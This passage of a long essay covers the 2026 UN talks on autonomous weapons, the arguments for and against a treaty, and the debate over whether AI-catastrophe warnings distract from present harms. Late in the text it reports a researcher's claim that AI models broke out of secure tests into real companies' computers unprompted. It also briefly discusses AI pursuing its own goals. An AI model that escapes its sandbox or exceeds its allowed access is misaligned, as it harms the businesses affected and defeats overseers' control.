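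International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that the first day ended without an agenda because Russia insisted, with no support from other countries, that observers speak only at the end of the session. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president over the exclusion of several non-member states. The talks ended shortly before five on the Saturday morning. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, so the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold favours a treaty, but Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* supports his account of the wording. It reports that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that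 some delegations had objected to the word, without naming them.

A mandate to negotiate a protocol would have settled that the result should be legally binding. Instead, the experts have two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. If they recommend a binding protocol, the member states must still adopt it by consensus, so any country that objected in November could block it.

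Under the consensus rule, a decision fails if a single member opposes it. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. That is about 78% of the membership, and a two-thirds majority would take only 86 countries. A treaty on weapons achieves more if the countries that own them have accepted it, which is why the rule exists. But consensus also lets a country that wants no binding rules take part in the talks for years and stop them at the end.

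Reports differ on who else refused. Khaama Press names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the proposal. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, adds South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany to those that preferred a non-binding agreement. Yet International Business Times UK, citing NPR, lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Excélsior mentions a 22 October statement in which 50 countries, including France, called it "urgent" to establish human control over the use of force. If NPR was counting the signatories of that statement, the conflict may be smaller than it looks, because a government can consider human control urgent without wanting a treaty to require it.

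Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the American delegation had looked for wording everyone could accept. Russia therefore took most of the blame. But the United States also got much of what it wanted, because the process may end without binding rules, though it runs for two years rather than five.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". She stressed that the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn, of the advocacy group Lex International, accused governments of "pushing the can down the road", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Nakamitsu has a point, since countries that had discussed the subject since the early 2010s have now agreed to draft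 something. But the mandate does nothing to make the states that objected in 2026 more likely to agree in 2028.

### The case against a new treaty

Governments that oppose a treaty argue that the law already covers these weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) also says that existing law applies to them. Whatever the weapon, an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. A commander who releases a drone that can't tell a farmer from a soldier already breaks the law. Countries that have joined the 1977 protocol must also check whether each new weapon would be lawful before they use it. On this view, a new treaty would either repeat these duties or ban attacks that are now legal, and its supporters have to justify such a ban.

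Minab gives this argument some support, because the UN mission reached its war-crime finding under existing rules. The failure was in obeying or enforcing the law, and another treaty would not necessarily fix that.

The best reply is that general duties leave much to the attacker's judgement. Whether a precaution was feasible depends on what the officers knew and how much time they had, which armies usually keep secret. A ban on weapons that select people as targets would leave less to argue about. However, it would be hard to verify, because a software update might remove a drone's need for approval without changing how it looks to an inspector.

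Opponents also argue that new limits could lead to more deaths by ruling out more accurate weapons. The United States made this case to the CCW in a 2018 working paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomy in weapons. Its examples included munitions that destroy or disable themselves if they miss their target, software that makes commanders more aware of civilians nearby, and automatic guidance that lets an army use fewer or smaller bombs. On this view, a government that banned these technologies in the name of humanity would be responsible for some of the deaths that cruder weapons then caused. Heller makes the same point in his argument about machines that kill fewer civilians.

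The ICRC's proposal would still allow most of these examples. A bomb that disables itself does not select people as targets, and software that warns a commander about civilians isn't a weapon. The argument from accuracy is therefore mainly an objection to banning autonomous weapons that target people, and it holds only if those weapons would spare more civilians than human soldiers do. Nobody has shown this yet, though opponents of a ban can fairly answer that nobody ever will if a treaty forbids the weapons first.

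Another objection to limits is that enemies would ignore them. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, recently warned against "quoting laws to men with swords", although he was not talking specifically about autonomous weapons. A country that gave up these weapons while its neighbour kept them could lose a war. Campaigners reply that the weapons are fairly cheap to make and may spread to armed groups and criminals, so powerful countries would also gain from limits. The low cost supports both sides, because a weapon that anyone can build is more dangerous but also harder to ban.

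These objections would justify a narrow treaty with exceptions, which governments would write during negotiations. They are a weaker justification for refusing to negotiate. A military power may refuse anyway because a treaty could damage its reputation even if it never signed, as happened with landmines.

### What the bans on blinding lasers and landmines needed

In October 1995 the members of the CCW, under the same consensus rule, banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army routinely used them in war. The ICRC had argued for years that deliberately blinding a soldier was cruel in a way that even killing him might not be.

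Horror at blindness helped win support for the ban on blinding lasers, but governments could also support it out of self-interest, because the weapons had limited military value and any army's soldiers could be blinded by them. The protocol was also narrow. It left armies free to use lasers to measure distances or disable optical equipment, even though these might blind someone by accident. The United States had been developing lasers that could blind, but changed its policy shortly before the conference ended.

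Campaigners for the landmine ban, by contrast, could bring survivors who had lost their legs to meet the delegates. By the mid-1990s, mines were killing or maiming many thousands of people a year, a large share of them civilians, often long after the fighting had stopped. The ICRC also answered the military argument for mines. In 1996 it published a study by a retired British brigadier, who looked at past wars and found little evidence that anti-personnel mines had made much difference to the outcome. Serving and retired officers from several countries endorsed the study.

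Even then the CCW only tightened its restrictions on mines. Canada invited countries that wanted a full ban to negotiate one separately, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. They finished within about a year, and 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. Its preamble stresses "the role of public conscience in furthering the principles of humanity", so the language of the Martens clause did reach a treaty banning a weapon. Survivors, officers and a government willing to hold the talks outside the CCW helped to get it there.

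The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States still used hardly any of these mines in the following decades, which suggests that a treaty can influence a country that rejects it. But the ban has weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, had accepted the humanitarian case for the ban when they joined, but they felt threatened and decided in 2025 to leave.

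The campaign against autonomous weapons lacks the main advantages of both precedents. Armies expect far more from these weapons than they did from blinding lasers, which makes consensus much less likely. Campaigners also have no survivors comparable to those of the landmine campaign, because they can't easily find someone to bring to Geneva whose attacker was certainly a machine. Experts told the German news agency DPA there is still no evidence that anyone has used fully autonomous lethal weapons, whereas The Times of Israel, carrying an AFP report, says that Russia has reportedly used autonomous drones to kill in Ukraine. Both could be true if the experts want firmer proof than news reports, since a drone's wreckage rarely shows whether a person approved the final decision.

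The obvious next step is to negotiate outside the CCW, as Canada did on landmines. РБК-Украина's *Россия не сняла возражений* reports that Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in Geneva that countries can agree a treaty in 15 months, and the General Assembly already has a majority for negotiations. Such a treaty would at first bind mostly countries that don't make these weapons. It might still restrain the others, as the landmine treaty seems to have done, but probably less, because armies could do without mines.

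### The systems that a treaty might miss

A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not apply to Lavender or Maven. Antena 3's report on the talks nonetheless mentions the strikes on Gaza and Iran, and Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots complained after the conference about both autonomous weapons and "AI in the targeting cycle".

The talks came close to dealing with such software in September. According to РБК-Украина, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the experts' draft and removed a requirement that a person verify, before a strike, military targets chosen in advance by AI. Depending on its exact wording, that requirement could have covered target lists drawn up by a decision-support system. Both governments apparently opposed it, although they disagreed about much else.

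Even so, it might not have saved many people. People had checked the targets in Gaza and at Minab, however poorly, so a rule requiring only a check would have allowed those attacks. To prevent them, the rule would need to state what the person must look at, such as recent images or evidence that does not come from the same database, and perhaps how many targets one officer may approve per hour.

Delegations can't amend a pope's text, so Leo could write a sentence broad enough to apply to these systems as written. A Lavender score that the officer can't explain comes from an opaque process, and it is hard to call a 20-second check "effective, self-aware and responsible" control.

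## The charge that AI-risk essays neglect harms already happening

Pope Leo wrote about weapons and software that armies already have. The best-known warnings from inside the AI industry are mostly about systems that nobody has built yet, and critics say these warnings neglect the people AI is already harming. Two of the warnings, by Dario Amodei and Jacob Coxon, set off much of the argument in 2026.

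### "The Adolescence of Technology"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026, an essay of about 20,000 words (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). It is about what he calls "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone on a task for weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks it could exist within one or two years, though it might take considerably longer. To explain the danger, he imagines 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere around 2027 and asks what a national security adviser should worry about.

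Amodei describes five dangers. AI might have goals of its own and overpower people. A terrorist or disturbed loner might use it to kill millions, most likely with a biological weapon. A government or company might use it to seize power permanently. It might put huge numbers of people out of work and concentrate wealth in very few hands. The speed of change might also do harm that is hard to foresee, for instance if most people became addicted to AI in some way. Amodei doesn't think disaster is inevitable, and says the odds are good if people act carefully. He wants laws that force companies to disclose risks, a ban on selling advanced chips to China, and higher taxes on the rich. In January he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was asking companies and countries to pace it.

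Harms that have already happened appear mostly as evidence for these fears. Amodei mentions China's use of AI surveillance against the Uyghurs in a parenthesis. In one sentence, he argues that companies that have been negligent about the sexualisation of children can't be trusted with stronger models. He counts suicides linked to chatbots among the "early hints" of a larger problem. He says AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale, but his paragraph on them mainly explains why he concentrates more on biology. These passages add up to a few hundred words. He says rather more about how concentrated wealth already is, and dismisses one popular complaint, about data centres' water use, as not a real problem.

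In the part about seizing power, Amodei notes that drone warfare has already arrived in Ukraine, though "not fully autonomous yet". He supports arming democracies with AI against autocracies, and says this is why Anthropic supplies US and allied intelligence and defence agencies. He thinks democracies should use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", which he takes to forbid mass surveillance of a country's own people and mass propaganda. He is less strict about autonomous weapons, which he thinks democracies may need, but he wants great caution with them because a handful of people might control a whole drone army. He would treat some offensive uses as crimes against humanity.

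### Coxon's resignation statement

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a September 2026 post, he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thinks Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust no rival to be as careful.

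He warns of a danger still to come. CTech quotes his prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes another passage: "No other human activity poses this level of danger." He also asked researchers at AI companies whether they should keep their heads down because the work will happen anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions.

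Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, supported him in a separate thread. Marks wrote that senior employees are more worried than junior ones, and that researchers have no reliable way to make AI systems do what people intend, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Critics make five charges against texts like these, often several in one paragraph. They say that the essays omit present victims, draw attention away from those victims, serve the companies behind the essays, warn about disobedient AI while obedient AI is killing people, and make unsound forecasts. These charges need different kinds of evidence. A reader can check whether an essay omits present victims by searching its text, but finding out whether it distracted the public requires evidence from outside the text.

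### Leaving present victims out

The charge of omission predates both texts. On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, in support. Three days later Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on that paper replied through the DAIR Institute (2023), which Gebru founded. They wrote that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms", such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

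This was a little unfair, because they had just praised the letter for recommending watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic media, a response to one of the harms on their list. They also blamed longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, calling it a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harms. But people can worry about extinction without being longtermists. Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years, and most of the people who would die in that time are alive today.

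The victims Gebru and her colleagues named were migrants at automated borders, artists, gig workers and people traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. They did not mention war. A year later, Saqib Bhatti made killing central to the charge when he complained in *In These Times* about silence on Lavender.

Current Affairs' *“AI Ethics” Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use* extends the charge to "AI ethics" as a whole. Its author, who has worked in AI research for nearly ten years, complains that the field makes "essentially no mention" of military uses. The criticism covers both people who fear rogue AI and people who study bias in chatbots, a problem the essay considers real but minor by comparison. If the essay is right, some of the people who complain about neglected harms also overlook the deadliest use of AI.

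Amodei's essay is a good test of this charge because it is long and comes from the head of a company that sells AI to the military. The critics are right on the facts. In about 20,000 words, he never mentions Gaza, Israel or software that selects targets. The only current war he names is the one in Ukraine, where he treats drones as a legitimate means of defence and a sign of what is coming. He could not have mentioned the Minab strike, which came a month later, but +972's report on Lavender was already almost two years old.

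The omission is odd, because Gaza would have supported Amodei's argument. He fears that a government could use powerful AI to generate "a complete list of anyone who disagrees with the government". By Yuval Abraham's account, Israel's army had already used Lavender, a much weaker system, to list people to kill. Amodei also writes that today's autocrats depend on human subordinates, who "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". Orwell reached such a limit when he held his fire in Spain. But if Abraham's sources are right, the hurried approval of Lavender's list suggests that people can abandon those limits even when an army still needs their consent.

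The way Amodei divides the risks may explain the gap. He worries that a democracy will misuse AI against its own citizens, and his two absolute prohibitions protect those citizens. A democracy that uses obedient software to kill foreign civilians doesn't fit well under any of his five headings. His rule about not becoming like an autocracy might forbid bombing families in their homes, but he doesn't apply it to any actual strike.

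Amodei's defenders can reply that an essayist may choose a subject. A doctor who writes about the next pandemic has no duty to discuss malaria, and Amodei says at the start that he is writing about AI more capable than today's. That would be a complete defence if he only described a danger, but he also asks the world to accept the "overriding importance" of this issue in comparison to "the thousands of other issues that dominate the news every day". Coxon also ranks AI development above war by claiming that no other human activity is as dangerous. Writers who rank their subject above others should say something about those others, though their ranking may still be right.

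The charge is also too broad if it covers everyone who warns of catastrophe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the most prominent of them, devoted one of his four 2021 BBC Reith Lectures to AI in warfare. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by Russell, Stephen Hawking and many AI researchers, that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Amodei's support for American weapons has also drawn criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many contributors take extinction by AI seriously. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, posted there, calls his argument "strange" because he concedes that the Chinese people themselves are the most likely victims of their government's AI.

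These examples show that some people who fear extinction also oppose military uses of AI, but not how many do. They also concern weapons more than target lists. A person could sign the 2015 letter without objecting to Lavender, because people approved its targets. Bhatti's complaint about silence on Lavender therefore remains partly unanswered, though it is hard to check because he names none of the people he accuses.

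### Drawing attention away

The distraction claim is about how an essay affects readers, journalists and governments after it appears. Readers of an essay that leaves victims out might never have thought about them anyway, in which case the omission takes no attention away from them. Even if an essay mentions victims on every page, it can persuade readers that something else matters more.

Gebru and her co-authors wrote in 2023 that it is dangerous "to distract ourselves" with a fantasy of utopia or apocalypse. Another co-author, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." In October 2026 the science writer Philip Ball made the same argument in Prospect, quoting Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who thinks that regulators who plan for "a future fantasy"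 will lose sight of who holds power now. The Nation argued that month that talk of out-of-control AI "helps us avoid thinking" about AI that does exactly what its owners want.

Amodei makes the same complaint in reverse. He writes that many American policymakers either see nothing to worry about in AI or are "distracted entirely by the usual tired old hot-button issues". He also thinks some of the public's anger about AI is aimed at the wrong things. So both sides believe attention is scarce and the other side is wasting it. If concern about one danger instead makes people more alert to others, both complaints are much weaker.

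Coxon's post is a small example of how that might happen. It drew more than 115 million views within about a day, and The Nation used that attention to tell readers about Lavender. But one article proves little, since the magazine had covered Gaza for years and might have printed something similar anyway.

### Serving the companies

Critics on the left and the right both say that the warnings are good for business, but they give different reasons. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Donald Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In his account, frightened politicians pass rules that only large, established companies can afford to follow. The socialist writer Richard Seymour treats the warnings as advertising, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. Ball similarly writes that enthusiasts and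 prophets of doom alike "proclaim the technology's awesome power".

Others apply the charge to particular texts. Mitchell said the 2023 letter promoted a story about AI that "benefits the supporters of FLI". FLI is the Future of Life Institute, whose major donors included Elon Musk's foundation. Quartz reads Amodei's essay partly as a "positioning statement" that presents Anthropic as the only company publicly expressing worry.

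Having a motive to make a claim doesn't make it false. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from talk about fires, but fires are still dangerous. One could use the same reasoning to dismiss Sacks, since a venture capitalist may have his own reasons to dislike regulation, but those reasons wouldn't show how dangerous AI is.

Coxon reports that executives tone down their fears in the press and admit them in private. If true, this counts against the advertising theory, because people exaggerating for profit would presumably sound more alarmed in public than in private. Outsiders can't verify his account, so his motives matter more. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, and said that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up the shares suggests that he is sincere, but he could still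 be wrong.

Amodei has much more to gain. Nolan reports that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion. But the regulations Amodei praises don't fit Sacks's theory very well. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to disclose how they manage risks, and Amodei points out that neither applies to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. A firm that wanted to crush newcomers would have little use for that exemption. His proposal to stop selling chips to China would hurt Anthropic's Chinese rivals, so it serves both his principles and his company's interests.

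The charge is more convincing as an explanation of what the essays leave out. Current Affairs notes how much military money goes into AI research. Carnegie Mellon University alone has more than 20 contracts with the US Department of Defense, including one worth more than $3 million for reconnaissance tools meant to increase soldiers' "lethality and survivability". Current Affairs argues that researchers with such funding are unlikely to list death among the possible harms of their work. This is plausible, but the funding figures don't show that anyone kept quiet because of the money.

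Anthropic is a mixed case. The Decoder reports that some critics responded to Amodei's essay by pointing to the company's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir. Yet the company's quarrel with the Pentagon over terms of use shows that the contract did not silence it on every issue. Still, Amodei did not object to decision-support systems such as Maven in either the quarrel or the essay. He may have kept quiet because of the money, or he may think such software is acceptable. His support for lethal operations within certain limits suggests the second, and a critic who disagrees would do better to challenge that view than his motives.

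### Fearing AI that disobeys

This charge builds on the point in The Nation that AI helped to kill in Gaza by following orders. If that is how AI kills people, a researcher who spends a career making AI obey has misunderstood the problem and may make it worse. Seymour argues more generally that treating machines as if they had wills of their own hides the human purposes behind them. Gebru and her colleagues had said much the same in 2023, when they wrote that those who build AI systems are accountable for what they do.

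This charge applies fairly well to Coxon and Hubinger, since they most fear a disaster in which people lose control. It hardly applies to Amodei, because two of his five risks assume an AI that follows instructions, which he compares to a country of mercenaries. He writes that people should worry about powerful groups using AI to seize or hold power, "likely substantially more so" than about lone killers. His remark about subordinates who refuse inhumane orders is also a good reason to fear obedience, because an army of perfectly obedient drones, with no one like Orwell in it, would carry out those orders.

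Current Affairs makes the narrower charge that the "bad actors" in such warnings never include the US Department of Defense. This also only partly applies to Amodei. When he ranks the actors who worry him, he puts democracies that are competitive in AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies. But he worries that democracies might tyrannize their own citizens, and doesn't discuss what they might do abroad with the weapons he wants them to have.

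Amodei and The Nation also agree more than their tone suggests. Both want governments to control AI more strictly, and both think some uses of it should be crimes. The Nation wants to punish people who commit war crimes with existing tools, while Amodei has in mind large-scale surveillance, propaganda and certain attacks by fully autonomous weapons.

Disobedient AI is no longer entirely hypothetical either. Marks noted that models from several developers had recently broken out of secure tests and into the computers of real companies, "even though no one asked them to do this". These break-ins harmed businesses, which is far less serious than a bombed home, but they make it hard to maintain that AI does harm only on somebody's orders. A government could reasonably worry about both problems. Solving one wouldn't solve the other, since software that never disobeyed would still have drawn up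 the same list in Gaza.

### Forecasts that nobody should trust

Ball's main complaint in Prospect is that journalists accepted Coxon's and Hubinger's claims without asking where they came from. People assumed that those who build a technology know best where it is heading. Bender, whom he quotes, objects to how "expertise is being constructed" in the news, with critics of the industry either ignored or labelled as sceptics. This is a fair point about journalism. Someone who knows how to train a model has no special knowledge of how governments would respond to a crisis, and the risk of extinction depends partly on their response.

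Ball also points to the field's poor record of predictions. Some of the researchers who founded it in the 1950s expected machines with human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades, but a computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997. He adds that "artificial general intelligence", the industry's name for its goal, covers an arbitrary selection of abilities that happen to be measurable and commercially useful. He also says that very few cognitive scientists think today's AI is conscious.

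Most of this does not undermine Amodei's argument. He defines powerful AI by what it could do, and an AI that could design a plague would be dangerous whether or not it was conscious or could feel empathy. An ability can be both commercially useful and deadly. The record of failed predictions is more relevant, because it shows that AI experts have been badly wrong about timing. Amodei admits that he might be wrong too, and writes that nothing in the essay "is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". He also rejects the best-known argument that AI will inevitably seek power, because he considers it a vague conceptual argument rather than proof. He and Ball therefore share some doubts about confident predictions. Coxon and Hubinger sound much surer, so Ball's criticism applies more strongly to them.

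Ball himself says the real counter-argument concerns "the framing" and not the probabilities. But a forecast can be framed in a self-serving way and still be correct, so anyone who wants to reject it has to address the probabilities.

The charge does little to help present victims. If every forecast of extinction were wrong, nobody would be any safer from Lavender. Ball's own list of present risks includes internet "slop", stolen intellectual property and lost jobs, but no targeting systems. Taking the forecasts seriously might do more for the victims of these systems. As Current Affairs argues, an AI capable enough to take over people's jobs would be far more frightening if someone meant to kill with it. A person who believes Amodei's predictions therefore has more reason than a sceptic to ask what armies are already doing with AI.

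## Whether talk of future catastrophe draws attention from present harm

Warnings of catastrophe may lead people to ask what armies already do with AI, or to think about that even less. Which effect they have is a question of fact, but critics who call the warnings a distraction usually assert an answer without evidence, as do many of the people who reply to them.

### The claim as an argument

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues collected versions of the claim from the press and rebuilt them as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk about existential risk increases AI hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI. The second premise is that if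 the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt both effects. For each, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of catastrophe caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harm. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than fear does. Executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down risks. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. One of them, Uuk, works for the Future of Life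 Institute, which published the 2023 letter that the critics attacked, but readers can check their reasoning for themselves.

The Newsom example is out of date. He has since signed two bills that California's legislature passed in the same session. SB 53, signed in September 2025, deals with catastrophic risks from the largest models. SB 243, signed two weeks later, requires companies that offer chatbot companions to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

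Most critics have a simpler mechanism in mind than those four effects:

1. Talk of catastrophe shifts attention towards catastrophe.
2. Attention is limited, so existing harms get less of it.
3. When existing harms get less attention, people do less about them.

The second premise is incomplete. Even if attention is limited, warnings about extinction distract from existing AI harms only if they take attention from those harms in particular. A front-page story about extinction displaces another story, which could be a report on Lavender or on a celebrity's divorce.

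There is good evidence from outside AI that the second and third premises can both be true. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters. They found that the American government was less likely to send relief if a disaster coincided with another big story, such as the Olympic Games. The Games don't affect how much help victims need, so the most likely explanation is that they pushed the disaster out of the news and that officials were responding to the news. However, a warning about AI concerns the same broad technology as Lavender, so it could also lead reporters to the subject, and the dispute is about which effect is larger.

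A warning about future catastrophe distracts from existing harms if they receive less attention than they would have without it, even if that attention grows. For example, if coverage of AI targeting doubled after a warning but would have tripled without it, the warning drew attention away from that harm.

### What readers think after headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first two premises on ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing.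 ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts all had the same style.

Everyone then rated several possible outcomes of AI on whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed the average rating.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
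|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a change that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if the headlines had no effect, about three would still look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

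The headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, consistent with the first premise. In February, the headlines also made them more inclined to believe it could cause immediate harm, which is the opposite of distraction. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

The exception is the May result for impact, where the headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger June experiment found a slight rise. Judging from its published figures, the true change in June probably lay between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, which makes a fall as large as May's unlikely. But June was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and each person rated every statement instead of one.

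The design also favours a finding of no distraction in two ways. First, the control group read nothing, whereas an article about extinction ordinarily takes the place of another article. Critics would want to compare its readers with people who had read an investigation of Lavender instead. Second, if a year of public warnings of catastrophe had already dulled concern about present harms by 2024, the control group would have been affected too.

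Among present harms, participants worried most about bias, misinformation, lost jobs and ethical problems in general. A participant who remains just as worried about her job after reading about extinction may never have thought about Gaza, and these ratings would not show that.

Hoes described the result more carefully than the article's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reads much more into the result, saying that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, more accurately treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals,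 but not as an answer about institutional agendas, funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

That gap matters because institutions have less attention to spare than individuals do. A reader can easily worry about two things, but a committee with one free afternoon has to choose a subject for its hearing. Hoes and Gilardi therefore tested the distraction claim on readers, for whom it was least likely to be true.

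### Whether warnings of extinction win attention at all

The first premise is open to question, because people can hear a warning and ignore it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 18 short messages to 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose the most and the least compelling. This method forces people to choose, whereas people who rate messages one at a time tend to give them all high marks.

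Messages about jobs came first, and those about children also scored highly. Those about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest participants.

If extinction is the theme that moves people least, it is unlikely to draw much of their attention away from present harms. Search data suggest the same. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, few people searched for "AI extinction" even after the open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The public noticed these existing harms despite more than two years of warnings about extinction.

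But a message that persuades few people can still fill the news, as Coxon's post did less than a year after this test. The ranking is also only relative, and nobody in the test had to sign anything. Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction seriously, but they recommend jobs and children as better subjects for campaigns that would lead to rules on all AI risks. If campaigners follow that advice, their fear of catastrophe will lead them to draw some attention to existing harms. This would do little for people under bombardment, because none of the six themes was the use of AI to choose targets.

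### What happened in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues defend the warnings partly by citing a check, made in late 2023, of what followed that spring's open letters. The person who made it works in AI governance and admits to being closer to those who fear catastrophe than to their critics. The check covered policy, Google searches, followers on X and grants, and also compared AI with environmental campaigning.

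President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November fits the distraction claim better, since three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. But that may be because a summit of governments naturally takes up dangers that cross borders.

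Public interest in present harms mostly rose after the warnings. People searched more for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" than in the months before, and critics such as Emily Bender gained followers on X faster. Funders also continued to support the critics. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded. That was nearly four times as much per year as the foundation's previous grant to the group, $0.57 million over five years in 2021.

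Searches for lethal autonomous weapons, the subject closest to AI-enabled violence, were the exception. They were lower on average after the warnings than in the months before. A rough statistical estimate showed no clear link between this drop and interest in extinction, so the drop may have another cause.

These figures are only weak evidence against the second premise for 2023, because interest in every aspect of AI was soaring after the release of ChatGPT. Critics might have gained even more followers and money if nobody had mentioned extinction. The check concluded that the argument about distraction was unimportant, since people who agreed on the size of the risks would have little left to argue about. But two people could agree that catastrophe is a serious danger and still need to know whether talking about it harms anyone else.

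Some of this evidence is also out of date. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so the federal government's best-known effort against AI bias ended because of an election, not because of talk about extinction. Events in Britain are harder to explain for people who deny that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm. Fear of catastrophe had led the government to set up an AI Safety Institute around the time of its summit. In February 2025 it renamed this the AI Security Institute and said that the institute would not focus on bias, an existing harm, although the government may have been trying to please Washington.

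### Newspapers, conferences and company rules

News coverage shows little sign that talk of catastrophe crowded out other concerns. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About 7% mentioned existential risks. Half mentioned effects on society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third mentioned legal problems and violations of rights. An article could count in several categories.

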